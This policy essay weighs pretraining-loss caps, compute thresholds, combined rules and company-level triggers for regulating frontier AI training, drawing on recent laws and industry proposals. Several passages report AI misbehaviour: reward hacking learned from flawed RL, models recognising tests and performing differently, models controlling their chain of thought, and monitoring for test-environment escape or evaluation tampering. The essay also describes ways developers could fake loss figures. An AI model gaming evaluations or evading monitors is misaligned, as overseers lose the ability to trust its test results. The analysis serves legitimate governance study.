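Research on smaller models partly supports the claim that abilities follow loss. Du (2024) found that models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data, did equally well on a range of tasks if their pretraining loss was the same. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain threshold. But the models in each comparison shared a training corpus, tokeniser and architecture, all of which differ between competing developers.

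However, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Small, seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change how performance scaled. Loss may therefore rank one company's base models (models fresh from pretraining) well without being much help in predicting which skills the next one will have.

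### The weaknesses he concedes

Pachocki names four weaknesses of a limit on pretraining loss, including the difficulty of comparing developers and the lack of a direct link between perplexity and any task that people care about. Without that link, it would be unclear which abilities a limit of 0.70 restricts. He also accepts that loss does not measure progress outside pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning, which made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.

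The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as a programmer's choice between two equally good names for a variable. As models approach this minimum, each further reduction in loss becomes smaller but may represent a larger gain in ability.

How much progress a loss limit allows depends heavily on where the floor is. Suppose OpenAI's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. If the floor is 0.30, the removable loss, which is the part above the floor, falls from 0.46 to 0.40, or by 13%. If the floor is 0.60, the removable loss falls from 0.16 to 0.10, or by 38%. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla, ten times the compute removes about 29% of the removable loss. If the same rate applied here, this drop would need about 2.5 times the effective compute with the lower floor and about 23 times with the higher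 one. Evenly spaced limits, such as 0.76, 0.73 and 0.70, would therefore allow different amounts of progress at each step, and no one can yet say how large the differences would be.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He thinks it has three drawbacks as a limit: it doesn't account for RL, it is easy to game, and a cap on it would push developers towards more RL.

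His strongest evidence comes from OpenAI's models. ITHome gives their losses from OpenAI's curve and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score | Under a cap of 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Forbidden |

A loss cap of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. No cap on loss alone could have stopped o3 without also stopping GPT-4.5. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

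The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 is large. It equals roughly a year and a half of progress at the rate since reasoning models appeared, if a point on Anthropic's version of the index is worth about as much as one on Epoch AI's. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), the data scientist Ben Lorica likewise attributes much of this gain to RL. Faisal reports that Kaplan concludes that a model's loss sets a lower bound on its capability but not an upper one. A model with a very low loss is probably very capable, but one with a mediocre loss may be too.

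These figures show that a cap based on loss alone would not work. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, because he had conceded the point about reasoning and wanted other measurements as well. They also come from a period when pretraining at OpenAI had hardly advanced. People still disagree about how far RL can take a model whose base is held at a fixed loss. If post-training mainly draws out abilities that pretraining created, as Pachocki believes, the gains should eventually run out and the cap would start to limit what models can do. The rise from 127 to 149 shows that there was a lot to draw out at a loss of 0.90, but not whether a model at 0.80 could ever match one at 0.70.

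Kaplan's worry about pushing developers towards RL is about safety as well as evasion. Flawed RL tasks can teach reward hacking, so a developer that made up for a weaker base model with heavier RL might end up with a less trustworthy model. ITHome reports figures from Anthropic's system cards for an automated test where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. The score fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that newer models are also better at noticing tests, which could explain some of the improvement. The four models presumably differ in more than size, too, so these scores are weak evidence that a larger base model is safer.

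Lorica also points out that developers waiting at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train, then apply everything they had learned all at once when the limit moved. Critics of a pause have a similar fear about hardware growth during the pause.

Kaplan concedes that stronger base models can do more reasoning internally, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought when asked. But he thinks developers can still monitor for specific misconduct, such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if they make their monitoring models more capable as the monitored models grow.

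### How to make a loss look worse

Companies now compete to lower their loss, which is hard. If a rule set a minimum loss, a developer near that limit would want a higher figure, which is much easier to produce. Kaplan cites Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

A developer can crudely raise the measured loss without any training by adding a final step that takes a tenth of the probability from the model's predictions and spreads it over the whole vocabulary. Most correct tokens keep about nine tenths of their probability, so the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A model with a loss of 0.80 then appears to have a loss of about 0.90. After the test, the developer can delete the step to restore the original model.

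Other methods look more like ordinary design choices. If the official test used code, a developer could hold back some of the code in its training data until post-training. Developers commonly make smaller changes to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss noticeably. A developer could end pretraining just before this phase, report the higher loss, then run the same phase and call it post-training. If the rule used loss per token, a developer could also raise the reported loss by using longer tokens.

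Including worked solutions to problems in the pretraining data might greatly improve a model's reasoning while hardly changing its loss on company code. The limit would then be less strict, even though the developer had not manipulated the measurement.

### Is loss still better than compute?

Some people think the measure would still improve on the compute thresholds now in law, despite these faults. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected several of their reactions in a post of 30 November. The METR employee quoted earlier on gains in compute efficiency was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing, but thought those gains made it much better than compute alone. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural quantity to track and build limits around in many possible schemes.

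A limit on loss has its clearest advantage when training becomes more efficient. In the earlier example, where training efficiency triples each year, a cap on loss would still permit only the same base model after three years, though the developer would need only a twenty-seventh of the compute to reach it. Faisal reports that some of the 2026 Claude models that took less than 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier.

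The same property makes a loss cap harder for outsiders to police, because each year more companies could reach the limit at sites too small to stand out in satellite images or electricity records.

Mowshowitz supports publishing perplexity but thinks it leaves out at least half of what matters. OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and he infers that the company's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. He doubts that the mathematical breakthroughs show as much as Pachocki suggests, because a lower loss and a new skill can appear together without one causing the other when everything about the models is improving at once. For now, he cares most about how loss changes between successive models from the same company, which outsiders can follow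 without solving the problem of comparing losses between companies.

The flat part of the curve may be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured the loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI has said that the held-out text is small. A loss measured on less text is less certain. If losses on individual tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5 nats and were independent, a test on 10,000 tokens would have a margin of error of about 0.03, half the distance from 0.76 to 0.70. With a million tokens, the margin would be 0.003.

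Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this text, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.861 in the old units. The change of units would then have hidden some real progress during the apparent standstill after GPT-4.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, raised a different objection, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. This weakens the case for any particular number. It could also be a reason for caution, since developers might not learn which abilities lie beyond a limit until they cross it. Researchers at Google DeepMind made the narrower point that a low perplexity does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model that predicts text well will also predict the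 mistakes people commonly make.

### What an outside check would need

Microsoft has already run something close to a shared test. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's held-out code and got a loss of 0.819, near the figure for the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokeniser, so the numbers are directly comparable. According to thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called this access a special case and suggested that companies might need to use bits per byte and different test texts in future.

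A general rule would require a neutral body to hold a text that no developer had seen. The body could commission new writing and code across many subjects, or collect private documents with their owners' consent. Every test risks revealing the text, so the body would need to replace it regularly and run several older models on both the old and new texts to keep scores comparable. It would also have to set how much preceding text the model can read, because a page is easier to predict when the model can also read the pages before it.

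The verifier would then need access to the base model, because post-training can make a model worse at predicting ordinary prose. The verifier would also need the probability of every token in the hidden text, so a chatbot's public interface would not be enough. Developers of open-weight models sometimes publish the base version, which anyone can test. A developer with a secret model could load it onto a trusted cluster like Shavit's, which would release only the loss, or only whether the model had passed. The cryptographic proofs of loss described earlier might eventually make the cluster unnecessary.

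The test takes little computation. At two FLOP per parameter per token, a dense model with a trillion parameters would need 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for 10 million tokens. At 40% utilisation, a hundred H100s could do that in under ten minutes. The verifier would add up the loss over the whole text and divide by the text's length in bytes, so the result would have the same units for every tokeniser.

A verifier would spend most of its effort catching deliberately poor scores. If the developer had used the crude trick of spreading out the model's probabilities, the verifier could undo it by inspecting the model's final steps, or by adjusting the probabilities on a sample of text before the real test. To find abilities the developer had suppressed or postponed, it could briefly fine-tune a copy on text similar to the test and see whether the loss dropped unusually far. A model would also be suspicious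 if it did badly only on the official type of text, or if its loss was much higher than its compute and data should have produced. The developer's saved checkpoints might also show a sudden rise in loss just before the test.

A rule would also have to apply after pretraining ends. If the verifier tested the weights again at later stages, a developer could not escape the limit by finishing pretraining later and calling it something else. But the verifier can test only the models it knows about. A developer could submit a weaker model and keep a better one on other chips, so a cap on loss would still depend on the chip registers and training records that a compute cap needs.

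## Combined rules

Total compute doesn't reflect gains from better algorithms, pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning (RL), and benchmark scores arrive late. A rule can cover some of these gaps by using several quantities together, but the result depends on how the rule combines them.

### Ways to join two conditions

Suppose a regulator has two tests for dangerous training runs. Each test misses 20% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

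If the rule applies only when both tests flag a run, it catches 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of dangerous runs and misses 36%. It wrongly flags 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of harmless ones. If either test is enough, the rule misses only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of dangerous runs, but it flags 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, of harmless ones. For 100 dangerous runs and 1,000 harmless ones, the results are:

| Rule | Dangerous runs caught | Dangerous runs missed | Harmless runs flagged | Share of flagged runs that are dangerous |
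|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% |
| Both must flag | 64 | 36 | 10 | 86% |
| Either may flag | 96 | 4 | 190 | 34% |

A rule that applies when a run meets either test suits a trigger threshold, where a false alarm leads to some paperwork. As a cap, the same rule would stop 190 harmless runs. A cap that applied only when a run met both tests would stop just ten harmless runs, but it would let through more than a third of the dangerous ones.

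A rule can also use one test to decide which runs get the other. This flags the same runs as requiring both, but the regulator applies the second test to only the 180 runs flagged by the first, instead of all 1,100. It then makes sense to set the first test loosely. If it missed 5% of dangerous runs and flagged 40% of harmless ones, the regulator would apply the second test to 495 runs, and the pair would miss 24% of dangerous runs and flag 4% of harmless ones. Heim and Koessler rely on this arrangement when they defend compute as an initial filter.

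Many company commitments require the developer to add a given safeguard if a model shows a given ability. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed commitments that depend on thresholds. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that such commitments rely on accurate evaluations, and it warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track for that role.

The last option is a weighted score, which adds the measurements together and limits the total. The next table uses the losses and index scores of the four OpenAI models that Kaplan compared. To put loss on a similar scale, it gives each model one point for every 0.001 by which its loss is below 1:

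| Model | Loss points | Index score | Equal weights | One quarter loss, three quarters index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | 127 | 111.5 | 119.3 |
| o1 | 96 | 142.5 | 119.3 | 130.9 |
| o3 | 98 | 149 | 123.5 | 136.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 124 | 137 | 130.5 | 133.8 |

With equal weights, a cap of 125 forbids GPT-4.5 and allows o3, but with the other weights, a cap of 135 allows GPT-4.5 and forbids o3. The data don't determine which weights are right, so whoever sets the weights decides which model is legal.

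The weights in a combined rule can also go out of date. METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before, without a comparable acceleration in its capability index, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's post. Weights fitted to the earlier period would have counted the recent drop in loss too heavily.

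### Tests that share their mistakes

Real tests are not independent, because the same thing can mislead both. If r is the correlation between the two tests' mistakes on dangerous runs and m is the share that each misses, the share that both miss is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 20% and r at 0.5, both tests miss 12% of dangerous runs instead of 4%. The same formula applies to harmless runs wrongly flagged. The table shows the results for three levels of correlation:

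| Correlation | Both must flag: dangerous missed | Both must flag: harmless flagged | Either may flag: dangerous missed | Either may flag: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 1% | 4% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 5.5% | 12% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |

As the correlation rises, the second test adds less, and at a correlation of 1 it adds nothing. A regulator who assumed independence would believe that a rule accepting either test would miss one dangerous run in 25, when the true figure might be one in eight.

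One shared cause of error is that models recognise tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how well six models heeded warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test attempts, compared with 5% to 24% of real ones.

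The result depended on how the model interpreted the test's purpose. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% of those where they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and the sample was only six models. Still, two tests built with the same artificial files and tools could both fail because a model misinterpreted their purpose in the same way. Compute totals don't depend on the model's interpretation, so a compute count and a behavioural test should share fewer mistakes than two behavioural tests.

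Developers can also cause mistakes on purpose. A cap that applied only to models with both a low loss and a high capability score would be little harder to evade than a cap on loss alone, because a developer would need to fake only one of the two measurements, and loss is easier to fake. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that to make its capability score look worse, a developer would have to weaken its product or submit false results, which an audit might expose. If the cap applied to models that met either condition, the developer would have to fake both measurements.

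### Shavit's conditional rule

Under Shavit's combined rule, a model that has had more than X FLOP of RL on code generation must not be trained beyond a score of Y on the benchmarks Z. The rule fits in one sentence, but a regulator would have to settle many definitions before anyone could apply it:

| Term in the rule | What the regulator must decide | What a verifier would check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether a fine-tuned or distilled descendant inherits the RL of its ancestor | Training records of both models |
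| RL | Whether fine-tuning on the best of many attempts counts | Training code and logs |
| Code generation | Whether tasks count if the model uses code only as a tool | A sample of the tasks |
| FLOP | Whether to include discarded attempts and the work of scoring them | Logs, partly checked by re-running |
| Benchmarks Z | Which versions, and whether passing Y on one is enough | Questions the developer has not seen |
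| Performance | Tools, time, number of attempts, and how to mark refusals and cheating | The tester's own results |
| X and Y | The two numbers, and what happens if the margin of error includes Y | Repeated tests |
| Trained beyond | When to test, and whether the order of events matters | Saved checkpoints |

Whether a training run exceeds the limit can depend on how the rule defines its terms. The invented model in the section on training methods had 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP of RL, including the writing of attempts. Suppose 40% of that went on programming tasks and 20% on science problems that the model solved by writing code, and suppose the limit X is 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The programming tasks alone come to 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the limit. Adding the science problems brings the total to 6.2 × 10²³, which is over it. If the rule counted both kinds of task but left out the writing of attempts,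 the total would fall to 1.4 × 10²³, which is under the limit.

Rule-writers need to decide how to treat the order of events, because a model might already score above Y after pretraining, before any RL on code. The developer could then do RL up to X without breaking the rule, but would have to stop there, even though further RL on code might not raise the score.

The rule also permits a model to become just as good at programming through pretraining. If the danger is the skill itself, the regulator should limit only the score. The condition on RL is useful if RL adds a separate danger, such as reward hacking, or if the condition helps the regulator decide which models need expensive tests.

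A rule of this form makes compliance easier to show, because a developer only has to show that one of the two conditions was not met. If chip records show that the developer's RL could not have reached X, nobody needs to test the model. If the model scores far below Y, the developer would not have to disclose its RL tasks, which it might regard as trade secrets.

### What lawmakers have combined

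President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or with more than 10²³ FLOP using primarily biological sequence data. Because the second condition combined data with compute, it could cover specialised models at a thousandth of the general threshold without covering every chatbot of the same size. The word "primarily" weakened it, because a general model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of it on biological sequences, would have used 90 times the lower threshold on biology without meeting either condition.

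The order also used a combined condition for computing clusters. It covered those that could perform 10²⁰ FLOP per second and whose machines sat in one data centre, connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under 12 days. The government would have learned about the cluster even if its owner never reported a run.

The EU's AI Act also provides two routes to the same duties. Besides the models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission can designate others as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists what the Commission must consider:

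- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the dataset;
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach among businesses, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

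The Annex assigns no weights to its criteria, so the Commission must use its judgement when designating a model. The Annex lets the Commission designate a small student model that learned from a very capable teacher, which the compute threshold could miss. But user numbers exist only after release, so they cannot help limit a training run in advance.

California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with both high training compute and high revenue. A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and RL, counts as a "frontier developer". If its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The revenue condition spares companies that might struggle with compliance costs, but revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model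 is.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue. It requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had used the cost of training as a threshold. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which addressed the problem of small models trained from large ones. Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two laws and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

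In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a lower compute threshold with a broader financial test. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by a company that has over $500 million in AI-related revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded company that has not yet sold anything. The financial test as a whole would keep the lower compute threshold from reaching dozens of small developers. The proposal would also go further than the state laws by requiring independent evaluation and giving the government power to block or deter dangerous deployments.

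The following table applies these rules to four invented developers, each of which has trained only the model shown:

| Developer | 2023 US order | EU systemic-risk duties | SB 53's heaviest duties | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New company: 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, no revenue, $2 billion on research | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| University: DNA model, 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Only if general-purpose and designated | No | No |
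| Large company: student model, 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, $5 billion AI revenue | No | Only if designated | No | No |
| Smaller company: 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, $100 million revenue, $600 million on research | Yes | Yes | No, only the lighter ones | No |

No rule covers all four. No numerical threshold covers the large company's student model, however capable it is. Adding another required condition, such as a high benchmark score, could only exempt more models. To cover the student model, a rule would need a condition that is sufficient on its own, as designation is in the EU.

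This gap may widen. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. If so, the compute condition in the state laws would exempt such a developer, whatever its revenue.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled, though that could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The leading federal bill is the Frontier Act. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, was a variation on it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that the draft was stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others, and that it might be no better than no federal law because it would override so much state law.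 One critic, Nathan Calvin, said the draft set an enormously high bar for the government to block a company's systems.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports on a much stricter bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Such a ban also requires choosing a measurable quantity to indicate whether a planned training run would produce such a system.

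### Kaplan's set of measures

In his December post, Kaplan argued for using several measures together instead of limiting loss alone. He would keep loss as an early warning and also track the finished model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

A measure of general capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, includes gains from RL that loss does not capture. Direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors address a different danger, since two models with the same general score may not be equally easy to supervise. The third measure covers the company's research as a whole, because a model of ordinary capability could still be part of a runaway process if thousands of copies were designing its successor.

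Anthropic has begun to measure AI's part in its research. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that since August, Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development work and taken part in more than 90% of it. Anthropic would therefore already exceed a 50% cap on work Claude takes part in, but would be well under a 50% cap on work Claude leads. The company could also lower the 26% figure by having employees approve more of Claude's decisions, even if Claude still did the same work.

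The resulting acceleration is also hard to measure precisely. METR's estimate of a doubling was very uncertain, but Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If a law capped the speed-up at a factor of two, Anthropic and METR could accept the same data and still disagree about whether Anthropic had broken the law.

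A model that recognised tests might distort its scores for both capability and evasion. This would have less effect on the measure of AI's role in research, which comes mostly from records of work, so that measure is a valuable addition even though it is vague. To turn these measures into a rule, a regulator would still have to decide whether a high reading on one of them was enough to stop a run.

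Kaplan would add two safeguards. The first is to embed outside evaluators in the company, as Amodei proposed. These evaluators matter because the strongest models may never reach the public. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on the company's version of the index, while an internal model scored 186.3 in November, a gain that a regulator testing only released models would have missed.

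Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that evaluators test the developer's specific safety claims and report publicly on whether they are true. According to thezvi, companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property.

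The second safeguard is a delay before internal use. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Amodei has suggested that the delay initially last about 60 to 90 days for significantly more capable models. There would be limited exceptions for safety work, and the regulator could extend the delay. The article also describes a 14-day delay after every model finishes training, which Amodei expects to lengthen over time.

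The best score among Anthropic's internal models rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November, or about 3.5 points a month. As a rough estimate based on that pace, a delay of 60 to 90 days would keep research assistants 7 to 10 points behind the newest model, while a 14-day delay would keep them less than two points behind. Even 90 days is only about a third of the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggested.

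### OpenAI's successive limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman suggest a series of capability thresholds, each with its own conditions. A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one. They favour using perplexity alongside other evaluations to set the thresholds, and they want the decision on whether a developer may pass the first to depend on monitorability. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki likewise wants a framework of successive limits to follow the first.

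This design restricts a run only if the model is above the capability threshold and the safeguards are inadequate. As with any rule that requires two findings, missing either one lets the run go ahead. Suppose the capability test and the safeguard test each wrongly clear 20% of dangerous models. If the errors are independent, 36% of dangerous models would go ahead. A developer could reduce that figure by setting the capability threshold low, so that nearly every advanced model had to pass the safeguard test.

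The two companies' plans overlap more than their dispute over loss suggests. Amodei's legislative outline offers lawmakers a choice between limiting the compute used for capabilities research and forbidding work on models above a given capability unless matching safeguards are in place. UA.News reports that he prefers the second option, which has the same structure as OpenAI's thresholds. Kaplan's measures would give a regulator more ways to judge when a model had reached such a threshold, while OpenAI's plan specifies more clearly what a company must do next.

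Amodei and OpenAI differ most on enforcement. Amodei wants federal law, licensed auditors and an agency with the power to stop a release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments might have, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures. OpenAI accepts that interpreting shared standards will require some judgement. An agreement between competitors to slow down could break competition law, so even willing companies might need government approval.

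### The cost of extra conditions

Every added condition gives a developer something else to dispute. Shavit's rule has at least eight terms to define. If a developer's lawyer had an independent 10% chance of finding a workable objection to each, the lawyer would have a 57% chance of finding at least one. A plain compute cap also needs definitions, but most of them concern how to count FLOP.

Combined rules can be harder to check, too. A verifier enforcing Kaplan's set would need index scores, access to the model for tests of evasion, and records of who did what in the company's research. These require different specialists, and the research records could expose plans for future products. If any one condition is enough to restrict a run, the verifier must check them all before clearing it. If the rule restricts a run only when every condition is met, the verifier can stop as soon as one isn't,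 but the developer can avoid the restriction by hiding just one.

A short rule with a penalty may constrain a company more than a long list of self-assessments. thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and worries that a company could easily meet the formal requirements of a risk report without serving its purpose.

Combining measures is most useful when they fail for different reasons and the cheaper one comes first. A second capability benchmark that tests the same skills and uses the same software as the first would add disputes but little information.

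### Regulating the company

The policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the trigger for regulation should be a feature of the company instead of the model. They suggested total annual spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as an example threshold. A large developer would have duties covering all its relevant work, regardless of which of its models passed a technical threshold.

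Proponents of rules that apply to companies above a spending threshold give several reasons. Technical properties such as training compute can quickly become poor signs of capability. Companies also train many models, modify them and combine them into larger systems, so it is hard to define in law where one model ends and another begins. Much of the risk depends on a company's conduct, including how it protects its weights and uses unreleased models. A spending threshold also spares small companies and researchers from checking every experiment against a legal definition.

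Events in 2026 strengthened the case for a company-level trigger. Most of Anthropic's released models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, its best model was internal, and AI's contribution to research became a separate concern. A company-level trigger would cover all three. Accountants already audit companies' spending, but a regulator would still need to decide how much of a general software budget counts as AI research.

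One objection to company-based rules is that a small company can also build a dangerous model. Distillation and better algorithms reduce the spending required, and a specialised biological model may need very little. A fixed spending threshold also exempts increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. If training efficiency tripled each year and other costs stayed the same, a training project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $37 million in three years. Defenders can answer that the first developer to reach a new level of capability will probably be a large one, and that separate rules can cover narrow dangers such as pathogen data.

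Companies might also split up to stay under the threshold. SB 53 addresses this by counting affiliates' revenue, and a spending rule could do the same. Joint ventures and customer-funded research would be harder to assign to a single company. Under a treaty, a government laboratory might have no revenue and could keep its budget secret, so a verifier would have to count chips instead.

The main limitation of a company-level trigger is that it determines whom to regulate but not what to prohibit. A law can use spending to decide which developers must accept evaluators, secure their weights and report their research, but to cap a training run, it also needs a quantity that applies to the run. Dean and Larsen avoid needing one by capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, but a company within that cap could still train one very dangerous model.
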